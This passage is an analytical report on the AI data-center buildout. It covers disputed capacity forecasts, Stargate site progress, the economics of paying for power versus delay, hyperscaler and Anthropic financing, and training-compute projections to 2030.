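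A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. SemiAnalysis says it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running at the end of 2026, but as of June that prediction had only matched CoreWeave's own guidance. The delays SemiAnalysis documented are better evidence that it checks developers' promises. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the builder promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but satellite images from mid-December showed enough cooling equipment for about 25 MW. The builder had promised to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. It was probably complete ten or eleven months after that promise, in January or February 2026, which is still very fast for the industry.

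So SemiAnalysis accepts that delays are common. It disputes how much of the capacity that anyone should have expected in 2026 is affected.

Both firms sell help in telling real projects from speculative ones. Sightline's customers include utilities, lenders and equipment makers, and Zou and Taylor used their letter to announce a new product for judging whether a data center will be built. Sightline therefore has a reason to stress how unreliable announcements are. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to technology companies, industrial firms and Wall Street investors, which gives it a reason to stress how unreliable other trackers are. In its rebuttal, it told investors that cancellations wouldn't hurt equipment suppliers and urged readers to buy its data. Both firms share their full project lists only with paying clients, so outsiders can't compare the lists site by site.

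### Estimates of what will be built

Later estimates extend beyond 2026. A September article by Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online. This forecast seems to be mainly about timing, because EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* describes a Goldman estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule.

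EconoTimes reports that only 35% of announced US capacity may ever be built. The figure comes from an analysis of thousands of planned facilities, but EconoTimes doesn't name who did it, so the figure is hard to assess. Uptime Institute's estimate is lower, at about a quarter, partly because it also allows for data centers that open but never reach their planned power.

| Source | Estimate | Capacity it covers | What has to happen |
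|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | 50–70% | Due worldwide in 2026, sites above 50 MW | Opens by the end of 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs, via Martucci | 50–60% | Planned for the next few years | Opens, apparently on schedule |
| Zou and Taylor, June 2026 | About 50% | Announced in the US | Opens at some point |
| Unnamed, via EconoTimes, October 2026 | About 35% | Announced in the US | Opens at some point |
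| Uptime Institute, January 2026 | About 25% | Proposed sites above 100 MW | Opens and reaches its planned power |

All of these percentages depend on how much capacity developers announce, and announcing a project takes little commitment. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) counted 36 GW of newly disclosed US capacity in the first quarter of 2026. *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that 8.9 GW became operational worldwide in all of 2025. Because developers announce so much more than they build, the share built would stay low even if every serious project were finished on time. The same problem affects BloombergNEF's warning, reported in August in Walton's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026), that the Texas pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay.

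Many data-center projects fail, mostly because they lack power, permits, equipment or a financed plan. A lack of customers hasn't been the main cause so far, since developers who finish a building can almost always fill it. In the main US markets, only 1.4% of data-center space was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

### Construction forecasts to 2030

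Forecasters disagree by far more than the trackers do. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect yearly US additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. At a steady percentage rate, the five years add up to:

21 + 30 + 42 + 59 + 84 ≈ 236 GW

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts a total of 118 GW in 2030, including capacity already running before 2026. SemiAnalysis expects developers to add about twice that total in five years. Different definitions of capacity may explain some of the gap, since a whole site can draw 40% more power than its computing equipment, but that difference is far too small to explain all of it.

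BloombergNEF has also raised its forecast for 2030. Its July figure was 52% higher than its December 2025 figure, which implies that the earlier forecast was about 78 GW. It raised the forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW in the meantime. If many of those projects are speculative, BloombergNEF could later reverse some of the increase.

There is more evidence for 2027, because builders have already started most of the data centers that can open that year. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) raised SemiAnalysis's forecast in October from 43 GW to more than 50 GW, apparently worldwide. The investor Brad Gerstner had called 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW.

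The October article identifies 40 campuses due to deliver more than 24 GW in 2027. Most are more than half finished and have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If a quarter of this capacity slipped into 2028, roughly the rate Sightline found for 2025, those campuses would still deliver 18 GW. The hundreds of other sites in late construction would need to add only 7 GW to reach Gerstner's figure, so his figure is probably too low. For SemiAnalysis's own forecast to be right, those other sites would have to deliver more than 25 GW, and there is much less public evidence about them. SemiAnalysis also thinks memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, which would leave some finished buildings without chips for a time.

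### What has already been built

The best measure of total growth comes from chip sales. Growth slowed sharply after the first rush, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The data show some signs of further slowing since then, but these aren't statistically significant and could be ordinary swings between quarters.

Chip sales include chips that don't yet have a data center to run in. Satellite images and permits are a better guide to what is running, but they cover less of the total. In September 2026, Epoch AI had records for 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The table lists the six largest at the end of May 2026, the last month for which Epoch AI's data are observations rather than projections.

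| Campus | Main users | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 92,000 | 760,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 280,000 | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 250,000 | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0 | 450,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 | 370,000 |
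| Total | | 1.46 million | 3.34 million |

The six largest campuses together more than doubled their compute in five months, while headlines about delays were spreading. This overstates growth across all sites, because a campus that had stalled would not be among the six largest. But sites like these matter most for training frontier models, and the six together added far more compute than any single site had at the start of the year.

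Compute at the largest single site doubles every seven months (3.3-fold a year) and power every ten (2.3-fold), according to Epoch AI. Compute grows faster because computing per watt improves by about 40% a year. Colossus 1 held the compute record with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Prometheus held it with 760,000 in late May 2026. That 7.6-fold increase in just under 21 months is equivalent to doubling every 7.1 months, which fits the seven-month trend.

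The record has grown faster than chip sales because developers have been putting a larger share of their chips into a few huge campuses. Its growth may slow to a doubling about every ten months, based on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, which goes from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028. Developers could still enlarge a site or open one that Epoch AI hasn't found, but the listed projects could also be late. New Carlisle, for example, reached 818,000 about four months later than Epoch AI first expected.

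### Stargate from announcement to operation

Stargate is a good case for comparing promises with results because it has been widely publicized. OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced it in January 2025 as a $500 billion program. That September they named five more sites, which were to provide 7 GW over the next three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025).

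Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined all seven US sites in April 2026. It found work under way at every site, with just over 9 GW planned in total, but only Abilene was running. The table combines these findings with later reports and gives capacities for whole sites.

| Site | Planned capacity | Work began | Progress by April 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | 0.3 GW running | Half running in late May; the rest due by November |
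| Shackelford County, Texas (Frontier) | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | Roof going onto first building | First chips expected around January 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations | Waiting for a gas pipeline; full power expected in mid-2028 or 2029 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Steel and roof of first building | First building was due by October 2026 |
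| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations | No later report |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations | No later report |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some land cleared | No later report |

Construction at **Abilene** has gone fairly well. Contractors started work before Stargate was announced. Each of the site's eight buildings holds about 125,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that one was running in September 2025, two in December and four by late May 2026. In April, Epoch expected the last building to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, but it later moved the date to November. SemiAnalysis's October article cites Abilene as an example of a giant site that developers have actually built.

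Even the number of working buildings is hard to establish from outside. Epoch AI first reported 0.6 GW running at Abilene in April, then cut the figure to 0.3 GW six days later.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A tracker of OpenAI's plans would record a cancellation, even though a data center is still being built on the same land and will add about as much to the total supply of compute.

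**Jupiter**, whose fuel cells still need a gas pipeline, is the clearest case of a well-funded site running late. In March, New Mexico officials refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected first power only in 2029. By September, others at SemiAnalysis thought full power was possible in mid-2028. The firm's date for a single troubled project can move by many months in one summer, even if its total forecast is steady.

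The program as a whole was not far behind schedule in April. Its three-year schedule runs from September 2025 to September 2028, and Epoch AI projected that the five largest unfinished sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028. It is too early to know whether they will be finished by then, because four-fifths of the planned capacity depends on construction that had barely reached the walls and roofs. Once Abilene is complete, about an eighth of the 9.6 GW in the table will be running.

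That fraction can fall when new campuses are planned, even if no site is delayed. In August 2026 OpenAI gained a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, with an initial 4.25 GW and room for 3.75 GW more, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). Adding the first phase to the seven sites raises the total to almost 14 GW and lowers Abilene's share from about 13% to 9%.

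### Fast growth with many late projects

Sightline's figures show that construction can reach a record even in a year when many projects are late. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and 16 GW was due in 2026. The table shows how much would open at different rates of delay. The last column assumes that each new gigawatt does 40% more computing than one opened the year before.

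| Share of 2026 capacity that is late | Opens in 2026 | Power added, compared with 2025 | Compute added, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 GW | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 30% | 11.2 GW | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 8 GW | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |

If about a third of the capacity were late, new compute would grow 2.5-fold, the same rate that Epoch AI measures in chip sales. Epoch AI's trend is therefore compatible with at least the lower end of Sightline's range. If half the capacity were late, growth in new compute should have dropped to about 1.9-fold, unless developers added much more at sites that aren't on Sightline's list. They quite possibly did, since SemiAnalysis has found many such sites.

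Growth doesn't slow if a constant share of projects open a year late, or even if all of them do. If the capacity due to open doubles every year and half of it always opens a year late, each year's openings are half of the capacity due that year plus half of the capacity due the year before. That total is three-quarters of what was due that year, but it still doubles every year. Growth also doesn't slow if developers cancel a constant share of their projects.

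Growth slows when the late or canceled share keeps rising, or when the number of projects started each year stops increasing. Sightline expected the late share to rise in 2026, since developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of equipment and labor. A drop in announcements may be an early sign that project starts will stop increasing too. The 36 GW that Wood Mackenzie counted in the first quarter of 2026 was 19% less than in the previous quarter, as developers turned from announcing new sites to working on existing ones. But construction starts matter more than announcements, and SemiAnalysis reported in October that US hyperscalers were starting more construction than ever.

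## Can capital buy its way past the bottlenecks?

Hyperscalers kept starting new construction in 2026 although turbines, transformers and memory were scarce. In December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Power makes up a small part of the cost of AI compute, so developers can pay well above the usual price for it, and far more than most other customers can. They can also use options that other buyers reject, such as expensive on-site generators or a grid connection that the utility may interrupt.

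More spending can overcome the bottlenecks only if power is cheap relative to chips and the unpopular options work at scale. Higher prices also have to increase the supply of power and equipment, rather than just reallocating the existing supply.

### What a month's delay costs

Power is cheap relative to chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the finances of a 100 MW data center over twelve years. In the model, electricity costs an American site less than 5% of its revenue. The paper also cites an estimate that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs.

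The effect on a developer's choices is easiest to see in an example. Take a site that draws 1.1 GW all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour:

yearly power bill = 1,100 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.58 billion

If the site cost $35 billion and its owner writes that off evenly over five years:

cost of one idle month = $35 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $0.58 billion

The owner could therefore pay double the normal price for power for a year and break even if that brought the opening forward by one month. If it brought the opening forward by a year, the owner could pay about thirteen times the normal price for a year and still break even.

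Different inputs don't change the answer enough to matter much. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost at $25–30 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it can reach $50 billion, according to The Information. At those figures, an idle month would cost between $0.46 billion and $0.92 billion. Under a stricter calculation that spreads the cost of the buildings over twenty years and uses a grid price of about $92, doubling the power price for a year would have to save about two months to break even.

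The result depends most on the assumption that the owner has already bought the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a delayed site may have little money tied up in them. Without chips, the owner in the example would have only about $11 billion of idle buildings and utility works. Over twenty years at 8% interest, these cost roughly $120 million a month, so paying double for power for a year would be worthwhile only if it saved about five months.

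A developer that hasn't bought its chips still loses profit when its site opens late. In the Carnegie model, which includes this loss, a year's delay costs a 100 MW site about $550 million in lifetime value. Scaled up to 1.1 GW, that is about $0.5 billion a month, close to the cost in the simple example. Doubling the electricity price for the site's whole life would cost less, $441 million per 100 MW. But these results depend on high profits, since the modeled site earns nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running. If compute sold for little more than it cost to provide, a developer that hadn't bought chips would lose very little by waiting.

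### Power that other buyers refuse

By Fowlie's prices, developers who use on-site gas to avoid the queue pay $5–75 per megawatt-hour more than they would for grid power. For the 1.1 GW site, that would add between $50 million and $720 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of leaving the site's equipment idle for six weeks.

However, developers often have to pay the premium for longer than they need the generators. On the terms of Meta's ten-year contract in Ohio, power for the 1.1 GW site would cost about $5.5 billion more than grid power, so the site would have to open nine or ten months sooner to break even. That still looks worthwhile, because Fowlie puts the wait for a grid connection at four to seven years. Developers who own their generators can also recover some of the cost by reusing them elsewhere, as xAI did when it moved turbines to its second Memphis site.

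It is harder to judge whether AI data centers would accept less reliable power. Even the lowest grade of ordinary data center is supposed to be available 99.671% of the time, or all but about 29 hours a year. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that for AI sites, speed and scale matter more than perfect uptime. But McKinsey's 2026 analysis *Powering AI* found that data center operators had shown little willingness to cut AI work at peak times.

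The low cost of power also explains this reluctance. In the example, an idle hour costs about $800,000 and saves only $66,000 of electricity, so a utility would have to offer about twelve times the normal price of electricity to persuade a running site to shut down. But for a developer still waiting for a connection, the small yearly cuts in the Duke study cost far less than waiting another year. Utilities should therefore get much more flexibility from new data centers than from those that already have full service.

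### The cost of the hurry to everyone else

Fowlie accepts that the premium makes sense for the developers but doubts that their speed is worth as much to the public. A six-month lead could be worth a fortune to Meta, mainly because it would win customers and profits that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. The public would gain only from having the technology six months earlier. Companies in a race like this tend to spend more on speed than it is worth to society, and AI developers spend part of that money on burning gas in small, inefficient generators.

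Pollution fines may not restrain them. A fine equal to the damage works well if a company's profit roughly matches the public benefit of its work, but a company that values speed much more highly will pay the fine and carry on. In September 2026, New Jersey fined the developer DataOne $1.1 million over 62 gas generators at a data center. The 1.1 GW site in the example would lose that much if it sat idle for less than an hour and a half, and a site a tenth of the size would lose it in about fourteen hours.

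Fowlie may be too pessimistic about the public benefit if users gain much more from AI than they pay for it, but the people living near the generators bear the pollution either way.

### When higher prices bring more supply

A rich developer can get power sooner without adding to the total supply. If it buys another AI developer's place in a turbine factory's schedule, its data center opens earlier and the other developer's is delayed. If it outbids a utility for a turbine, AI gets more power but other users get less. Utilities allocate grid connections by place in line, and offering more money doesn't usually move a developer forward.

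High prices have been slow to produce new power plants. Turbine prices have nearly tripled since 2019, yet SemiAnalysis forecast that the United States would add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with additions picking up only from 2028. Buyers could pay even more. In the Carnegie model, doubling the cost of on-site turbines lowers the value of a 100 MW data center by $168 million, less than a third of the cost of a year's delay. Turbine supply depends mainly on whether manufacturers expect high prices to last.

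Suppose a turbine maker could add a production line for $600 million. The line takes three years to build and then earns $100 million a year for as long as prices stay high, so it needs six years of high prices to pay for itself. If the boom ends five years from now, the line gets only two, and the company loses $400 million. Raising today's price doesn't help much, because the new line has nothing to sell yet.

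American suppliers have particular reason to worry about this. US dispatchable capacity (from power plants that operators can turn on when needed) barely grew for about two decades after the gas-plant boom collapsed in the early 2000s, according to Foley's *The Great Power Up*.

Customers can give suppliers a reason to expand by taking on the risk that demand falls. If a buyer commits to six years of output and pays a large deposit, a turbine maker has reason to build a new production line even if it expects the boom to end sooner. Memory makers have obtained five-year contracts of this kind. Technology companies are also considering paying directly for power plants and transmission lines, according to Mills.

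High prices increase supply fastest when the supplier can use existing buildings and doesn't depend on another scarce input. This is one reason TSMC has expanded packaging faster than turbine makers have expanded their output. It also helps if the new capacity has other customers. A utility that builds a gas plant for a data center can sell the power elsewhere if the data center fails, but a turbine factory needs continued orders for new gas plants.

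Better information about demand can encourage suppliers too. McKinsey found that requests to connect large users were about nine times the demand it considered credible for 2030. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility introduced stricter terms for large users, its list of requests fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. A utility can plan new lines more confidently for the customers that remain.

### Spending more than they earn

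All of this assumes that developers have the money. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business takes in from customers minus its running costs. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent more on capital projects than their combined operating cash flow, for the first time in records going back to 2011. The table uses figures from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). The two approximate figures for 2025 follow from the share of cash flow that the companies paid to shareholders.

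| $ billion | First nine months of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | About 422 | 542.9 |
| Capital expenditure | About 279 | 556.9 |
| Free cash flow (what is left) | 143.5 | −14.0 |
| Share buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |

Capital expenditure doubled while cash flow grew by 29%. Epoch AI had expected spending to overtake cash flow at about this time, since spending had grown by roughly 70% a year since 2023 and cash flow by 23%. But Meta's spending passed its cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, rather than in late 2027 as the earlier trends implied. Those trends put Alphabet's crossover in early 2027, but it had negative free cash flow in both the second and third quarters of 2026, although a European fine and a stock of chips for sale added to the third-quarter deficit.

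These companies are far from running out of money. All five were profitable on Epoch AI's figures, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its life. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds even though its cash flow still covered its spending.

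The companies also plan to spend more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed outside suppliers for delivering data-center capacity late, so construction still limited the company more than money did.

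Faster growth in spending than in cash flow soon makes outside funding important. If the two start level and keep to Epoch AI's trends, then after one year:

share from outside = (1.70 − 1.23) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 28%

After two years the share would be 48%. According to Mills, Goldman Sachs similarly forecasts that hyperscalers worldwide will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and that debt will pay for about 35% of their capital expenditure. Those figures imply capital expenditure of about $1.2 trillion in 2027.

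Goldman estimates that the whole industry's capital spending on computing, data centers and power will total $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031. That averages less than $1.3 trillion a year, hardly more than the hyperscalers alone would spend in 2027 on Goldman's own figures. Either Goldman expects growth almost to stop after 2027, or the total is too low. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites a September forecast by Arete Research that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That forecast also looks low, because on Fitzgerald's figures they would spend almost all of that $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027.

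### Lending against Anthropic's future revenue

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have much less cash than the hyperscalers and depend more on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centers. Anthropic had announced the data-center program in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and lenders committed much of the money before revenue rose sharply in 2026.

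About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, so they have never lent far more than the delivered equipment is worth. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, has promised to cover part of any loss.

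| Debt | Amount | Interest | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Broadcom covers shortfalls, up to a limit |
| Senior, second part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom covers shortfalls, up to a limit |
| Junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | The lenders, after senior lenders are repaid |

The junior lenders took a direct risk on Anthropic and asked for 2.75 percentage points more than the larger group of senior lenders. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so Broadcom's promise alone is worth less than 2.75 points.

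The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for the cloud company Fluidstack, which will rent it and supply it to Anthropic. Google will cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, which should make lenders more willing to finance larger projects.

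The case shows that a fast-growing developer can raise tens of billions of dollars if a richer company backs it. It is less clear how many times Broadcom and Google can provide that backing. Broadcom and its lending partners want to finance more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of that if it supported the same share. Its exposure would shrink as customers paid, and later deals may need less support, but Broadcom's backing helps only while lenders trust Broadcom itself.

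### The credit market in autumn 2026

By October some lenders had become more doubtful. *AI债务融资激增*, from the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026), reported that bonds and loans for AI infrastructure were paying double-digit interest and that banks were finding it harder to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors. The price of insurance against default had risen sharply for Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom, to levels more typical of much weaker companies. Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities told clients that even the technology giants could be affected, because they had financially backed so many other companies' projects, though the analysts were not predicting a credit crunch.

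Mills (2026), in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*, reported that financiers had started to say openly that the spending might never pay off. New AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Comparing single months exaggerates the trend, because a few large deals can change the total. Microsoft's bond sale on October 29 raised more in a day than all AI borrowers had in September.

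Expensive credit is a bigger threat to a data center than expensive power, because capital makes up most of a developer's costs. On $35 billion of debt, an extra 1.65 percentage points of interest costs $0.58 billion a year, as much as doubling the power price in the earlier example. If a borrower had to pay 12% instead of 5.75%, its interest bill would rise by almost $2.2 billion a year.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are most at risk. Elon Musk has warned that hundreds of them could fail as new funding dries up, though his own companies compete with some of them. According to Goldman, hyperscalers account for only 40% of the credit raised for AI, so most of the borrowing is by companies with weaker finances or by single projects. If those borrowers can no longer raise credit, hyperscalers may take over some of their sites and equipment, but probably not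 all.

Construction delays make borrowing harder. A project that has borrowed keeps paying interest while it waits for a transformer or a gas pipeline, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that lenders may renegotiate the deal or abandon it. Alphabet has the opposite problem, because it can't easily postpone all the purchases it has agreed to make if customers or investors lose interest. At the end of September those commitments totaled $924 billion, about five and a half years of operating cash flow at its third-quarter rate.

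In November, Ma (2026) asked in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there was enough capital for everyone's plans. Brill (2026), who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, suggested in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit could set the pace of AI. It had already begun to do so for weaker borrowers. The largest hyperscalers could still raise tens of billions of dollars in a week, so chips and construction probably limited them more than finance did.

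### The risk of building too much

Lenders worry mainly that developers will build more computing than customers will pay for. McKinsey thinks this is unlikely, citing rising use of AI, contracts that cover much of the new capacity, and hyperscalers' strong cash flow. That cash flow is weaker evidence now that hyperscalers' spending has overtaken it.

McKinsey makes a better case that the United States won't build too much power. By 2030 it expects 40 GW of spare dispatchable capacity and 100 GW of committed new plants, against 120 GW of new demand and 50–75 GW of closures:

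shortfall = 120 + (50 to 75) − 40 − 100 = 30 to 55 GW

Even if data centers used much less power than expected, the new power plants could replace old ones that close. Chips have no comparable second use. They account for most of a data center's cost, and owners replace them every three to six years, so a company that buys too many can't just wait for demand to recover.

A data center's value also depends much more on demand than on anything its developer can do about power. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue has a proportional effect, a year's delay lowers the site's value about as much as a 3% fall in revenue, and a 20% fall would cut its value by about a third. A developer who pays a high premium to open early is therefore betting that compute prices will stay high long enough to recover the premium.

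Goldman notes that slower building could reduce the danger by giving demand time to catch up. Shortages of turbines and transformers may keep some investors from buying chips they would later regret. But the shortages don't protect a developer that has already bought chips and is still waiting for power, because the chips lose value before they earn anything.

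## How long can computing power keep growing, and what would a slowdown do to AI?

In the main forecasts, AI compute grows rapidly until about 2030 if investors keep paying. Growth should slow after that, because each further increase would take a much larger share of the world's money and electricity. The effect of a slowdown on AI is harder to predict, because developers can also make progress with better chips and algorithms (the methods they use to train and run models).

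### A 2024 forecast checked against events

Several later forecasts draw on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024). Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably do a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would continue the trend of roughly fourfold growth a year. For each possible constraint, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one developer could get, then calculated the largest training run this would allow.

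| Possible constraint | Supply available to one developer in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
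| Unavoidable delays within the calculation | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long:

power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

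As far as outsiders can tell, training compute has followed the trend. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any run that Epoch AI knew of. That is 25 times the total for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which works out to almost exactly fourfold growth a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2029.

Developers have published little about their largest runs since then, but their data centers are big enough to stay on the trend. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision for training, and training runs achieve 30–40% of the peak. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could therefore perform:

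1.11 million × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 operations

The trend calls for about 3 × 10^27 in the autumn of 2026.

The 2024 study's power forecast was too low. It assumed that total US data-center capacity would grow 15% a year and that AI would use about 30 GW of it by 2030. But the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW, probably at least half of it in the United States. SemiAnalysis expects another 21 GW of US data-center capacity in 2026, so AI should pass the study's 2030 figure about three years early.

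Epoch AI was more accurate about chip packaging. It expected capacity to grow 30–100% a year, and TSMC's has nearly doubled each year since the end of 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to have enough for the training run. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did over the past year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027. Epoch AI didn't expect processor wafers to be a main constraint, but they had become scarce by mid-2026.

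Power and chips still look sufficient for a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, but coordinating the chips may be hard. Beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data from other chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. On the current trend, training runs will reach that size around the start of 2028. Processing more data between adjustments to the model would help, if it doesn't make training less effective.

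### Newer forecasts to 2030

*Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025) is a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US utilities, and Epoch AI. It estimated that the largest training runs then drew 100–150 MW and would need 4–16 GW in 2030. The method divides growth in compute by growth in computing per watt and by growth in training time, because a longer run needs fewer chips at once. At past growth rates, power demand would rise 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.3-fold a year. The forecast is higher, at 2.2- to 2.9-fold, mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days. Beyond 14 or 15 months, a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first with a better model.

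If developers can't lengthen their training runs, though, they may accept slower growth in compute instead of building even larger data centers. Power use would then be lower than forecast. EPRI also didn't model whether suppliers could deliver 16 GW to one training run, so the range is an estimate of how much power developers would want if the trend continued.

The EPRI report projected that total US AI capacity would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. Extending trends in chip deliveries and in spending gave similar totals. Even if spending grew only 5% a year, the United States would have about 30 GW, because each year's new data centers add to the existing ones. Ostrovsky's more recent estimate is 100 GW in 2030 if the trend continues.

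The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, expects neither power nor chip production to stop training compute from growing at its current rate before 2030. It considers investment the main uncertainty. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 1–5 GW. The new edition uses EPRI's estimate of 4–16 GW but reaches the same conclusion about power.

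These forecasts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2026 report's chip estimate appears to come from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on that study, and adds that the study doesn't show developers will be willing to spend the money.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. That is about 35 GW on average, or 50 GW of capacity in use 70% of the time.

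### Why growth should slow later

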